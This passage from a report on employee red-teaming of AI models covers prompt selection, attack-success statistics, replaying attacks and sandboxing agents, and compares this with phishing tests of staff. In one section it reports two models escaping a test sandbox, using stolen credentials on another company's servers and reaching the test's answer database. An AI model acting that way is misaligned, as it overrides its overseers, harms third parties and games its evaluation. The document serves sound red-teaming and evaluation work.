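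0.70 × 10% + 0.15 × 20% + 0.10 × 30% + 0.05 × 40% = 15%

They could weight the results by other shares, such as the expected mix of customers. But they should assign these weights by the type of user each prompt imitates, not by the contributor's department, because a lawyer may have written as an angry customer, and an engineer as a lawyer. Even with suitable weights, the result won't show how often customers will encounter a failure, because contributors wrote the prompts to cause failures.

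Weighting also can't make up for too few prompts. If six of the 15 legal prompts succeed, the true rate for prompts like these could plausibly be anywhere from 20 to 65 per cent. A higher success rate for lawyers doesn't prove that they are better attackers than engineers, since they may have chosen easier targets or counted milder failures as successes.

Most programmes would do better to combine a small quota with selection for coverage than to use either method alone. The organisers could reserve five places for each department and fill the other 40 with prompts that expose failures not yet covered. They should use the same prompts when comparing model versions and publish each group's number of successes and attempts next to any overall rate.

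### Whether a few people can represent a region

Japan's team at the 2024 Singapore event had six people from two universities and three AI organisations, according to the University of Tokyo (2024). They could recognise stereotypes that a foreign tester would miss, but six people from similar workplaces can't represent the whole country. IMDA acknowledges that its small groups of experts may not have captured the diversity within each country.

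A group's makeup can affect which biases it chooses. Participants voted on the three biases of most concern in their country, and none of the nine countries chose disability or sexual orientation. The votes don't show that these biases are rare in Asia, since a small group may include nobody who experiences them, and one person who does can easily be outvoted.

Employees may be even less representative. Someone in a company's Jakarta office has a professional job, probably lives in or near the capital, and knows which answers the employer considers acceptable. Recruiting 60 people from that office instead of six would produce more prompts, but still from only one workplace.

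The organisers can start by describing the group accurately. "Prompts from four employees in Jakarta" is much more informative than "Indonesian prompts". They can also ask contributors what they know at first hand, because an office location doesn't show that someone speaks Tamil at home or used to work in a hospital. If two employees disagree about whether a joke is offensive, the record should include both opinions and the reasons for them.

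For harms that mainly affect one community, the company should also pay people from that community to review the prompts and the definition of harm. This would be particularly useful for groups with few or no members on its staff. IMDA recommends a similar consultation when organisers write guidelines for reviewers, so that the threshold for harm fits each country's expectations. Employees could still help find possible problems, but the company wouldn't have to treat their opinion as the community's.

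### Small groups and anonymous contributors

More precise labels make anonymous contributors easier to identify. In the STAR experiment's published demographics, one ethnic category contains 0.3 per cent of the 313 participants, which is one person. The researchers listed ethnicity, age and religion in separate tables, so readers can't combine them to learn more about that person. Colleagues can identify a contributor more easily than such readers can, because they know one another. If a company publishes a prompt labelled "legal, Singapore, Tamil speaker", many of the contributor's colleagues may know who wrote it.

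One remedy is to merge groups with fewer than, say, ten contributors. The organisers must count people rather than prompts, because two lawyers might have written all 30 legal submissions. However, merging can hide differences between groups. In the earlier example, combining legal with sales would give 120 submissions with a success rate of 25 per cent, which would hide the fact that the legal prompts succeeded twice as often as those from sales.

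Leaving a small group out of a table may not hide its figures. If the table gives the total and the figures for every other group, readers can find the missing figures by subtraction. To prevent this, the organisers would have to leave out a second group as well or omit the total.

They can also store authors' details separately from the prompts and limit access to one person outside the contributors' line of management. Reviewers need to know which user a prompt imitates and where the company will use the product, but they rarely need to know the author's department. A prompt could therefore carry the label "Tamil-speaking customer, Singapore" without revealing its author's details. The text may still identify the author, for instance by mentioning a project that only three people work on, so a reviewer should replace such details before sharing the prompt.

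Contributors should be free to leave the author labels blank. The organisers would then need to report how many did, because those people may differ from the rest. In the STAR experiment, for example, the demographics of 10.5 per cent of participants are unknown.

The Defense Department promised its clinicians and analysts anonymity, though DefenseScoop doesn't describe how the department protected it. More than 200 people took part, so the department could probably have published separate totals for each group without identifying anyone.

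## Running the chosen prompts against a model

After choosing and labelling their prompts, the organisers send them to the model and count how often it fails. Suppose a company runs 200 prompts once each on its hiring assistant, and the assistant fails on 12. The company can conclude little from this 6 per cent failure rate until it knows exactly what it tested and how much of the result was due to chance.

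### Version and settings

The organisers choose one target and keep its model version, system prompt, guardrails and sampling settings unchanged until the run is over. If the supplier updates the model halfway through, the organisers should start again, because otherwise the results will come from two different versions.

Testers often overlook temperature. *The Great Pretender* (2026), a study of how chance affects jailbreaks, criticizes most papers for neither fixing nor reporting it. Setting the temperature to zero makes a model pick the most likely next word every time, which seems like an easy way to get repeatable results.

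The same prompt can receive different verdicts on different runs, even at temperature zero. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four small open-weight models, using four temperatures and five random seeds (the starting numbers for a model's random choices). Between 5 and 12 per cent of the requests received different verdicts with different seeds at temperature zero, and between 13 and 24 per cent did at temperature 1. Some of this variation came from inconsistent grading by the judge model.

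*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because doing so also changes the model's behaviour. If customers will use the hiring assistant at a temperature of 0.7, the company should test it at 0.7.

### How often to repeat a prompt

A single attempt will usually miss a failure that happens only occasionally. If a prompt succeeds 5 per cent of the time, each attempt has a 95 per cent chance of failing. The chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts is:

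1 − 0.95^20 = 0.64, or 64%

The company would need 59 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the failure at all.

If a company runs each prompt several times, it can easily confuse the share of attempts that succeed with the share of prompts that succeed at least once. If 100 prompts each succeed 5 per cent of the time, about 5 per cent of all attempts will succeed, however many the company makes. But after 20 attempts each, about 64 of the 100 prompts will have succeeded at least once. Any report should say which rate it gives.

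Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2, a model from 2023. None succeeded when tried once, but when each was tried 100 times, their judge model counted half of the requests as successes. A keyword rule counted all 50, although some of the responses were incoherent or off topic.

Retries can also make an attack method look better than it is. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) discusses an earlier paper that reported an 89 per cent success rate for its own method and 31 per cent for a rival, but used the best of 392 responses per request for its own method and only one for the rival. In their own test at Microsoft, Chouldechova and colleagues sent undisguised requests 50 times each at a very high temperature and got a success rate of 83 per cent. The best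 specialised attack in a previous comparison had reached 88 per cent. The two tests used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the specialised attack may have added little to what repeating undisguised requests could achieve.

The average rate can also hide differences between prompts. Suppose five prompts out of 100 always succeed and the other 95 never do. The rate per attempt is again 5 per cent, but after 20 attempts only five prompts have succeeded, instead of the 64 or so expected if every prompt had a 5 per cent chance each time. Developers can concentrate on those five, whereas a small weakness spread over all 100 prompts may need a more general repair. The organisers should therefore record a separate success rate for each prompt.

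The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. A person who learns from each refusal will probably do better than it predicts, and one whose account the company blocks after three refusals will do worse.

Larsen recommends one response per prompt at temperature zero, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. He chose these numbers to identify a model's usual verdict. If a prompt succeeds once in ten attempts, a tester who runs it three times will probably classify it as safe. That classification matches the model's usual behavior, but it is of little use to a company worried about occasional failures.

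More repeats also make the overall average more reliable only up to a point. Under a simple assumption about how much prompts differ in difficulty, Miller calculates that asking for four responses per prompt instead of one halves the variance of the average, a measure of how much it would change from one test to another. Unlimited repeats would remove only two-thirds of the variance, because the rest comes from the choice of prompts. A sensible plan might be five attempts for every prompt and 60 for the few where a single failure would be serious.

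### A range for each category

For a test of this size, the company should report a range, such as a 95 per cent confidence interval, as well as a rate. The method used to calculate the interval would capture the true rate in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the test. The usual textbook interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured rate, which here gives 2.7 to 9.3 per cent.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that this version is too narrow for small tests. In simulations with 100 questions, its supposed 95 per cent intervals contained the true value only 92.5 per cent of the time. It also breaks down completely when nothing succeeds, because it then gives a range from zero to zero. They recommend the Wilson interval among other methods, as does *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) for pass-or-fail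 results. The formula is:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] ÷ [1 + z²/n]

Here p is the observed rate (0.06), n is the number of attempts (200) and z is 1.96. The result is about 3.5 to 10.2 per cent. The company can then do the same for each kind of failure:

| Failure | Successes / attempts | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unfair ranking of candidates | 6 / 50 | 12% | 5.6–23.8% |
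| Invented company policy | 4 / 50 | 8% | 3.2–18.8% |
| Leak of candidates' details | 2 / 50 | 4% | 1.1–13.5% |
| Insulting message | 0 / 50 | 0% | 0–7.1% |
| All | 12 / 200 | 6% | 3.5–10.2% |

The unfair rankings succeeded twice as often as the average, which the overall rate would have hidden. But the ranges overlap so much that the company can't yet put the first three categories in order. It also can't claim that the assistant never insults anyone, since the true rate for prompts seeking insults could be 7 per cent.

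### Prompts by the same author

All of these ranges depend on the 200 prompts being unrelated, which is unlikely if only a few employees wrote them. An employee who has found one good pretext will probably use it again, so her prompts will tend to succeed or fail together.

The design effect measures how much information this costs. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, gives the standard formula:

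design effect = 1 + (prompts per person − 1) × correlation

The correlation measures how similar the results from one person's prompts are. It is 0 if authorship makes no difference and 1 if each person's prompts all give the same result. With 20 prompts from each of ten people and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8. The 200 prompts then carry as much information as 200 ÷ 4.8, or about 42, unrelated ones. If the observed rate is still 6 per cent, the Wilson interval widens to about 1.9 to 17.6 per cent.

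Asking the same ten people for more prompts would hardly help. If each wrote 40 instead of 20, the design effect would rise to 8.8, and the 400 prompts would provide about as much information as 45 independent prompts. That number would stay below 50 even if they wrote thousands more. But if 50 people wrote four prompts each, the original total of 200 would provide as much information as 125 independent prompts. For measuring a rate, recruiting another contributor is much better than asking an existing one for another 20 attempts.

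The company must estimate the correlation from its own results, but ten people are too few to do this well. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb of about 50 groups for the usual statistical corrections. A small programme could instead recalculate the interval with correlations of, say, 0.1 and 0.3, and report how much the interval changes.

The same problem arises when one prompt produces many responses. Running 200 prompts 20 times gives 4,000 responses, but not 4,000 independent pieces of evidence about the model. Miller recommends averaging the results for each prompt and calculating the uncertainty from those averages. The prompts here also come in groups, so the calculation has to allow for the groups too. Allowing for groups tripled the standard error on a reading test with several questions about each passage. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in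 LLMs* (2026), which tested models on strategic games, intervals that allowed for shared prompts and settings were typically about four times as wide as Wilson intervals.

This correction matters when the company wants to know how the model would handle prompts from other people. If it only wants to know whether these exact 200 prompts still work, who wrote them makes no difference.

### Why the rate doesn't predict ordinary failures

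Even a precise rate of 6 per cent doesn't mean 6 per cent of recruiters' conversations will go wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues describe an attack success rate as an estimate for a particular population of attack goals, under stated conditions and a stated definition of success. Here the population is prompts that employees wrote to cause failures and that reviewers kept because they had worked at least once.

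Suppose recruiters hold 100,000 conversations a month and 50 of these resemble the test prompts. At a 6 per cent failure rate, the company would expect about three failures among those 50. That rate can't be used to estimate failures in the other 99,950, which might include hundreds of more ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong interview date. To estimate those, the company would have to check a random sample of real conversations, with suitable protection for the candidates' data.

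A high rate can also mean that the prompts were harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests. Ten were political requests meant to violate OpenAI's rules. They judged that answering would clearly break the rules in only one case and clearly wouldn't in two others. A model that answered those two helpfully would have looked less safe, even though it hadn't broken the rules.

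### Replaying a conversation

Prompts with several messages are harder to repeat, because later messages often depend on the model's earlier answers. Suppose an employee asks the hiring assistant for three reasons to reject a candidate. The second reason mentions the candidate's gap in employment, so the employee writes, "Expand on the second one." The assistant then speculates about the candidate's health.

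In the next version, the assistant answers the first message by asking which job the candidate applied for. If the test software sends the recorded second message, "the second one" refers to nothing. The assistant will probably ask what the user means, and the software will record a failed attack. But the assistant may be just as likely to speculate about health if a person answers its question and continues the conversation.

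The organisers could instead give the new version the whole recorded conversation, including the old version's answers, and judge only its final response. This keeps the attack coherent, but the new version is continuing from answers it might never have given. *TurnFlow* (2026), a test of how well models keep track of what users want, tried both kinds of replay. Scores rose or fell substantially depending on which model had produced the recording. These conversations weren't attacks, but there is no obvious reason attacks would transfer more easily.

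A third way is to let the attacker respond to the new model's answers. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of research on long conversations, calls a test static if the conversation is fixed in advance and interactive if the model's answers affect what comes next. The attacker can be a person or another model playing the user. Interactive tests are more realistic, and *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025) points out that fixed conversations can miss weaknesses specific to the new model. But interactive tests add variation, since two attackers may respond differently to the same answer.

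For most companies, a reasonable compromise would be to replay the recordings on every new version and have people retry the serious attacks before a release. Where the recorded words no longer fit the conversation, the testers can use the intended harm noted in the submission to guide the rest of the attack.

### Repair and retest

After a repair, the organisers run the same prompts on the old and new versions. They should not use the success rates from triage as the "before" figure, because they chose the prompts partly for doing well there. Suppose 100 prompts each have a true success rate of 30 per cent. Reviewers try each three times and keep those that succeed at least twice. About 22 prompts will pass, with an average observed rate of 71 per cent. On the next run their rate will fall to about 30 per cent even if the model has not changed, and the developers may wrongly attribute the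 drop to the repair.

Using the same prompts on both versions also lets the organisers compare results prompt by prompt. For example, 20 of 50 prompts might succeed on the old version and 12 on the new one. If the company instead treats these as two separate tests, the success rate has fallen by 16 percentage points with a margin of error of about 18 points, so the repair might have done nothing.

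The organisers can learn more from the individual results. Suppose ten prompts stopped working, two began to work and the other 38 gave the same result as before. The margin of error shrinks to about 13 points, so the improvement is probably real. Miller recommends this paired comparison because many of the same questions are usually hard for both models, and the comparison removes the effect of that shared difficulty. It also shows the two new failures, which the totals would have hidden.

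Sometimes a repair changes how well the judge works. If a judge catches 90 per cent of true failures and wrongly flags 5 per cent of acceptable responses, a true failure rate of 10 per cent will appear as 13.5 per cent:

0.90 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 13.5%

Suppose the repair reduces the true rate to 2 per cent, but the new model explains its refusals at length and the judge now wrongly flags 12 per cent of acceptable responses. The measured rate will be 13.6 per cent, so a successful repair will look useless. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend checking and reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each system. To do this, a person should grade a sample of responses from both versions.

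The retest also needs new wordings of the old attacks, and some legitimate requests to catch false refusals.

### Four uses for the prompts

Once the company has a collection of confirmed prompts, several teams may want it. They shouldn't all get the same ones.

| Use | What people do with the prompts | What a low success rate later means |
|---|---|---|
| Regression set | Rerun them on every new version | The old failures haven't returned |
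| Hidden test set | Keep them from developers and report only totals | The repairs probably work on similar prompts too |
| Safety training | Train the model to give better responses to them | The model has learned these cases |
| Guardrail tuning | Adjust a filter until it catches them | The filter recognises these cases |

A prompt that developers have used for training can stay in the regression set, where it helps detect the return of a known failure. But it no longer measures general robustness, because the model may have learned to recognise the wording without learning the rule behind it. For instance, training might reduce the success rate of 40 prompts about career breaks from 50 to 2 per cent. If the rate for hidden prompts about the same fault falls only from 50 to 35 per cent, most of the weakness is still there. A guardrail tuned on known prompts has the same limitation.

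OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes using a larger and more varied supply of attacks both to evaluate models and to make them safer. A staff programme that does both should divide its prompts into a training set and a hidden test set before training starts. The organisers should keep rewordings of one attack, or a family of similar prompts by one employee, in the same set. Otherwise the model could train on nine versions of an attack and be tested on the tenth.

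A hidden set also becomes less reliable as developers test against it, even if they never read the prompts. Suppose they try ten repairs, each of which leaves a true success rate of 20 per cent, and test them all on 50 hidden prompts. The luckiest repair will typically score about 12 per cent. If the company chooses that repair and publishes the figure, it will overstate the model's safety. The company could compare repairs on other prompts and use the hidden set only for the final choice, then replace some of the hidden prompts after each open call.

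### Turning human prompts into automated tests

A language model can also expand a few dozen good prompts into a much larger test. Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI did this for its image generator DALL-E 3. Human testers first found weaknesses involving misleading images, sexual content and self-harm. OpenAI then had GPT-4 write new prompts for some of these areas, modelled on the testers' prompts. In DALL-E 3, a language model rewrites the user's request before the image generator receives it. A GPT-4 classifier checked whether this language model had refused each forbidden request or rewritten it to comply with the rules.

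Sometimes the discovery was more useful than the prompt. Testers noticed that GPT-4 could encrypt and decrypt text in variants of Base64, a common way of encoding data. OpenAI then tested whether the model could encode a passage that another model could decode. Testers also found that GPT-4o sometimes imitated the user's voice without permission, and the company built tests to detect any departure from the assistant's set voice. An employee's odd result could lead to a new kind of test, even if her prompt never works again.

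Automated variants add less evidence than their number suggests. If software writes 50 versions of each of 20 human prompts, the company has 1,000 prompts, but with a correlation of 0.5 between versions of the same prompt, they carry only as much information as about 39 unrelated prompts. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by resampling whole questions, together with all their paraphrases, when it calculates uncertainty. Someone should also read a sample of the variants, because a small wording change can turn a forbidden request into a harmless one.

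Another approach is to add a few similar cases each time someone finds a failure. For *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, Lee and Kahng (2026) built software for people who write a model's standing instructions. The user marks a response as wrong and explains why. The software writes three similar cases, which the user also labels, and suggests a change to the instructions. It then reruns the whole collection and shows the old and new responses side by side.

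This is more systematic than what some companies do now. One of the five practitioners Lee and Kahng interviewed said three developers had tried roughly 100 queries in sessions of an hour or two and settled on the instructions if the results looked good.

In the main experiment, 16 university students wrote instructions for moderating online comments, once with the full software and once with a simpler version. With the full software, they collected about 14 test cases on average, and 52 per cent exposed a failure, compared with eight cases and 27 per cent with the simpler version. The students then labelled 20 comments they hadn't used while writing. The instructions written with the full software matched these labels better, scoring 0.69 against 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

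The result is encouraging but comes from ten-minute tasks and a small set of comments. The full software also suggested changes to the instructions, so the growing test set may not be the only cause of the result. In a simulation with fixed moderation rules, accuracy rose from 41 to 52 per cent after one round of changes, reached 59 per cent after seven and then levelled off. A staff programme could copy the idea without the software by asking each person who submits a confirmed failure for three similar cases and a sentence on what they have in common.

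### Testing models that can act

During a test, a model that only writes text can produce an offensive answer, but a model that uses tools, often called an agent, can also send that answer to a customer. If employees try to make an expenses agent approve a false claim, the organisers need to be sure that a successful prompt won't trigger a real payment.

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026), OpenAI was measuring how well the models could carry out cyberattacks, and had made them less likely to refuse such tasks. The test environment was supposed to be isolated, but the models got onto the internet by exploiting an unknown flaw in an internal service for downloading software packages. They then moved through OpenAI's research systems and used stolen credentials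 and further flaws to run code on the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They reached the database that held the test's solutions.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. OpenAI reported the flaw in the package service, tightened its infrastructure controls and added protections to its training and testing. This was a specialised test rather than a staff exercise, but one of the two models was already publicly available, so another company could have built a product on it.

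The package service had a legitimate use, but it also provided a way out of the test environment. Before a staff exercise, engineers should therefore check for indirect connections to the internet as well as direct ones. The safest arrangement is a separate network with invented data and mock tools that record what the agent tries to do without doing it. If the agent needs a real outside service, the network should allow only that connection. Someone outside the test environment should monitor its traffic and be able to shut everything down.

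Permissions are a second barrier in case isolation fails. The agent should have its own temporary account with access only to what the test requires. It shouldn't use the contributor's account, which may let it open payroll files or send messages in her name. For an expenses agent, a dummy payment service could accept any request and pay nothing. The testers would then record whether the agent tried to make the payment and whether the product's normal controls would have stopped it. An attempted payment is a failure by the model even if the controls would have blocked it.

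The organisers also need to restore the environment after every attempt. If an agent deletes a file on its first run, it can't delete the same file on the second, and the test software may record a success followed by a failure even though the agent behaved the same way both times. Without a reset, the 20 attempts aren't independent, so the calculation that gave 64 per cent doesn't apply.

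## How testing a model differs from testing people

Engineers can reset an AI agent after every attempt, but an employee remembers the last fake message and may tell colleagues about it. Companies that use simulated phishing therefore have to plan their tests and interpret the results differently from companies that test a model, even when the attacks look alike.

### Contests for writing fake messages

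KnowBe4, which sells security training and simulated phishing, promotes a contest that resembles an open call for adversarial prompts. *Advanced Educational Competition* (Grimes, 2025), a post on the company's blog, describes the "Make a Phish" format, in which employees invent fraudulent messages and submit them by email, on paper or through a shared website. The organisers can set categories for emails, text messages and voice calls, or for the funniest, trickiest and most realistic entries. Grimes suggests adding deepfakes for advanced groups. A trusted team chooses the winners. Nobody may send an entry to an unsuspecting person, and some contests also forbid using anyone's personal information, even if it's public.

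Grimes argues that people learn to recognise phishing by working out what makes it convincing. This is plausible, but he gives no contest results, and his employer benefits when companies take more interest in this kind of training.

Judges in a phishing-writing contest have to reward untested attacks, because nobody may send the entries. They can only guess whether colleagues would have believed a message, which is difficult to do. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues report that at UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system, a fake notice about vacation policy deceived 30.8 per cent of recipients, while one about enrolling for benefits deceived 7.6 per cent. A staff red-teamer testing a model submits its response along with the prompt, so a reviewer can see whether the attack worked.

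A security team might want to send the best entries to staff as real tests. Grimes doesn't describe a company that has done this, and in the field studies that identify the writers, security specialists, a training vendor or researchers wrote the messages. Employees could add details that these writers lack, such as which supplier always sends its invoices late. However, Grimes recommends showing everyone the winning entries, which would spoil them as tests. The team would have to keep some entries secret, leave the people who wrote or judged them out of the test, and remove anything that might embarrass a colleague.

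In one experiment, employees sent each other phishing emails they had written, but the recipients knew that one was coming. Chen, Sacré and colleagues (2024) recruited 105 employees of a European university for *The Effects of Group Discussion and Role-playing Training on Self-efficacy*. Some took part in a role-playing exercise between two small groups. Each group examined real phishing emails, had 40 minutes to write one, and sent it to the other group with two legitimate emails. The other group then had to pick out the fake. Other participants only discussed real phishing emails, and a control group had no training.

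Over the following three weeks, the researchers sent three simulated phishing emails to all the participants, who had agreed to this in advance. Both trained groups reported more of these emails than the control group did. Since discussion helped too, the result doesn't show that writing a phishing email makes people more careful. Only the role-playing group was significantly more likely than the control group to say they would ask for help with a suspicious email. The participants were volunteers, who may have been more interested in the subject than their colleagues.

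Chen and colleagues mention stronger evidence from an earlier experiment in one organisation, where people trained to think like a criminal were nearly three times less susceptible to phishing than people who had watched a video. A company could reasonably run a writing contest as training, but it shouldn't use the entries to measure how well its staff would resist an attack.

### How hard a message is to spot

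The click rate in a phishing test means little without some measure of how convincing the message was. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed the Phish Scale to measure this. Raters look for cues, or visible signs of fraud such as spelling mistakes, suspicious links or odd formatting. They also assess premise alignment, or how well the message fits the recipient's work. The hardest messages to spot have few cues and high alignment.

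An engineer who never handles payments would easily spot a badly spelled fake invoice from an unknown firm. The accounts team would find it hard to spot a fake that has no errors, names a regular supplier and arrives at the end of the month. If a company sends that second invoice to both departments, it should rate the difficulty separately for each, because the engineers have no reason to expect it.

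In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) tried out the scale at a US financial technology company. Two members of the security staff independently rated each of 19 messages, and a third helped settle disagreements. Each of 12,511 employees then received one message. Employees clicked on 7 per cent of the easy messages, 8.7 per cent of the medium ones and 15 per cent of the hard ones.

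This supports the scale, but there were only 19 messages, so even with many employees, one unusually tempting subject could have raised the average for its level. Rozema and Davis also question whether the scale will remain useful, because criminals can now use generative AI to write messages without the mistakes that raters look for. If criminals do this, raters will have to rely more on premise alignment.

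Hillman, Harel and Toch (2023) found that people at an Israeli financial institution with about 5,000 employees were more likely to engage with fake messages that used personalised wording.

Companies can also make themselves look safer by using easier tests. Rozema and Davis point out that an organisation with a target click rate of about 2 per cent may be able to meet it by sending messages that are easy to spot. A developer can likewise lower a model's attack success rate by choosing weaker prompts. Red-teamers could therefore rate each prompt's difficulty before the test, for example by how obviously hostile it is and how closely it resembles the product's normal work. They would need to check that these ratings predict what deceives a model, because the Phish Scale was designed for people.

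### Whether phishing training works

Many companies combine simulated phishing with embedded training, in which an employee who clicks on a fake message immediately sees a page explaining the mistake. The largest randomised trials suggest the training helps very little.

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2022) reports a 15-month trial that ETH Zurich researchers ran with a large company. The company sent eight fake messages to each of 14,733 employees. A randomly chosen half saw a training page if they fell for a message. That half clicked on roughly 6.1 per cent of the messages (3,593 clicks), compared with roughly 5.2 per cent (3,087 clicks) for the other half.

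Nobody had to read the training page, so the trial doesn't show that all training makes people more careless. One possible explanation for the result is that the page made people feel safe. Of the questionnaire respondents who remembered the page, 43 per cent said it had, but only 151 of the 1,000 employees who received the questionnaire completed it.

Ho and colleagues analysed eight months of tests on 19,789 employees in 2023 and found that training had a small benefit. Four groups saw different kinds of training page after clicking on a test message, while a control group saw an ordinary error page. On average across ten messages, the trained groups failed 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group, whose average failure rate was about 13.8 per cent. Employees who had recently taken the annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before.

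More than half of the visits to the training page lasted less than ten seconds, and employees completed the lesson in only 24 per cent of cases. Those who finished an interactive lesson had 19 per cent lower odds of failing a later test than those who started one without finishing. This may be because more careful people were more likely to finish. Ho and colleagues think the lesson itself may have helped, because people who finished a non-interactive page did no better than those who didn't.

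At the financial technology company, employees took their training before the test. About 10.5 per cent of them clicked, compared with 9.8 per cent of an untrained control group, and the difference was not statistically significant. Regulations required the company to train almost everyone, so the control group had only 462 people and the difference has a margin of error of nearly three percentage points. The trial could easily have missed a benefit as small as the one at UC San Diego Health.

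Compulsory training might work better. Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, studied 20 companies in one European group. Anyone who fell for a fake message had to finish a short course before returning to work. The share of fake messages that succeeded fell from 8.5 per cent in January 2024 to an average of 4.2 per cent in the last quarter of that year.

All of the more than 1,300 employees were in the programme, so nobody knows what would have happened without it. The messages also changed during the year, and success rates for the different designs ranged from 0 to 36 per cent. Tóth and colleagues conclude that employees who took the course were 70 per cent less likely to fail again, but 70 per cent is roughly the share of people who fell for one message and never fell for another. Many of them would probably have avoided the later messages without a course.

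*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) examined whether clicking on one phishing message makes people more likely to click on another. It used the records of 19,341 university employees and 17 phishing campaigns from 2016 to 2020. People who had clicked on one message clicked on the next 20 per cent of the time, compared with 9.3 per cent for people who hadn't. Clicking and then seeing the training page might have made people more careless, or some people might always have been more likely to click.

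Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking on one message raised the chance of clicking on the next by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points, after adjusting for earlier behaviour and lasting differences between people. Other differences would then explain between about a third and nearly all of the raw gap of 10.8 points. The university didn't assign the training at random, so these figures depend heavily on the statistical model. The effect was stronger when two successive messages used similar forms of persuasion. It largely disappeared when the training page appealed to emotions or explicitly encouraged people to report suspicious messages.

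In the ETH Zurich trial, warnings in the email program worked much better than training. Employees who saw no warnings clicked 3,964 times. An equally large group with short warnings clicked 1,427 times, and a third group with detailed warnings clicked 1,289 times. But the company added these warnings only to its own fake messages, so some employees may have learned that a warning meant a test. In normal use, warnings would also appear on genuine messages, and people might start to ignore them.

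### Where the two targets differ

| Point of comparison | Employee | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| What the attack exploits | Trust, haste, habit and willingness to help | Weaknesses in the model's training and instructions |
| Memory and warnings | Employees remember earlier tests and warn one another | Each run starts afresh unless the product stores past conversations |
| Repeatability | A second identical message is a different test | Testers can run the same prompt hundreds of times |
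| Consent and distress | Employees need fair notice and protection from upsetting messages | Testers need the owner's permission |
| Role or region label | Shows who receives the message | Shows whom the tester is imitating, or who wrote the prompt |
| Repair | Training, warnings and stricter payment rules | Retraining, new instructions or a changed guardrail |
| Success rate | Share of the people tested who fell for a message on one occasion | Share of runs that failed, for particular prompts and one version |

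The same pretext can work on a person and on a model for different reasons. Tóth and colleagues found that employees were most likely to fall for messages that appealed to their helpfulness or seemed to come from inside the company. Urgency and authority made no noticeable difference, and even the strongest effects were small. IMDA's testers in Singapore, however, sometimes got models to reveal hidden text by claiming authority. Security staff therefore can't assume an attack that works on employees will also work on a model, so they should test it on both.

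When employees warn each other during a test, they can change its result. At the financial technology company, half of the reports arrived within 21 minutes. Of the 17 messages that received both clicks and reports, nine were reported before anyone clicked. If the security team deletes a message after the first report, the click rate will depend partly on how quickly everyone else opens their email. Tóth and colleagues reduced this problem by dividing employees into 30 random groups, so people in the same department were less likely to receive the same message together. The company in the ETH Zurich trial sent its messages at random times.

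Employees' warnings are useful in a real attack. During the last five months of the ETH Zurich trial, their reports helped identify 252 real phishing campaigns. An attack on one run of a model doesn't help protect the next unless the product shares memory between them or a developer sees the failure and adds a guardrail.

Asking people for consent is fairer but makes a test less realistic, because people who know that a message is fake won't respond normally. In the ETH Zurich and UC San Diego Health trials, employees knew that their employer sometimes sent phishing tests, but not when. The company in the ETH Zurich trial didn't ask its employees for informed consent or explain the study to them afterwards. UC San Diego Health promised that results wouldn't affect anyone's job, but gave no explanation afterwards beyond the training pages. Chen and colleagues asked for consent in advance and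 still saw differences between their groups.

Harmless messages can also cause trouble. The company in the ETH Zurich trial planned a ninth message impersonating the chief executive, but cancelled it after it caused confusion. At the financial technology company, the researchers and managers ruled out highly distressing subjects such as a family emergency. A tester can send such a message to a model without upsetting the target, although it may still affect the people who write or read it.

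A role label also leads to different decisions when testing people than when testing a model. In the ETH Zurich trial, employees who mainly used one specialised program, such as the sales software in a shop, fell for more messages than office workers or people who rarely used a computer. The company could give the shop staff better protection. If prompts labelled "shop staff" often succeed against a model, the company should examine how the model handles that kind of request, because all the prompts go to the same model, whoever wrote them.

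Corrections also reach people and models differently. With embedded training, a company teaches only the employees who click. At UC San Diego Health, 9.7 per cent of employees clicked in the first month, but 56 per cent had clicked at least once by the eighth, so most of them had received no training after the first test. When developers repair a model, everyone who uses the repaired version gets the change at once, including any new faults.

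### One invoice, two success rates

Suppose a company sends a fake invoice to all 500 employees in its finance department on the same day, and 40 approve it. It also gives the invoice to one email assistant 500 times, and the assistant approves it in 40 runs, so both success rates are 8 per cent.

For the employees, 8 per cent is the share who approved one invoice on one day. They differ in experience, workload and knowledge of the supplier. The company tested the whole department, so the figure is exact for that day, apart from any recording errors. But the company doesn't know how the department would respond to a different invoice, or to the same one at the end of the month.

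For the assistant, 8 per cent is an estimate of one system's chance of approving the invoice in any single run. If the true chance stays the same and the runs are independent, the 95 per cent Wilson interval is about 5.9 to 10.7 per cent. If the company repeats all 500 runs, it should again expect about 40 approvals, but probably in different runs, because the first 40 didn't come from a group of especially careless copies of the assistant.

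The employees' average could hide large differences. Perhaps 100 people in the department each have a 32 per cent chance of approving a fake invoice, and the other 400 each have a 2 per cent chance. The company would then expect 32 approvals from the first group and eight from the second.

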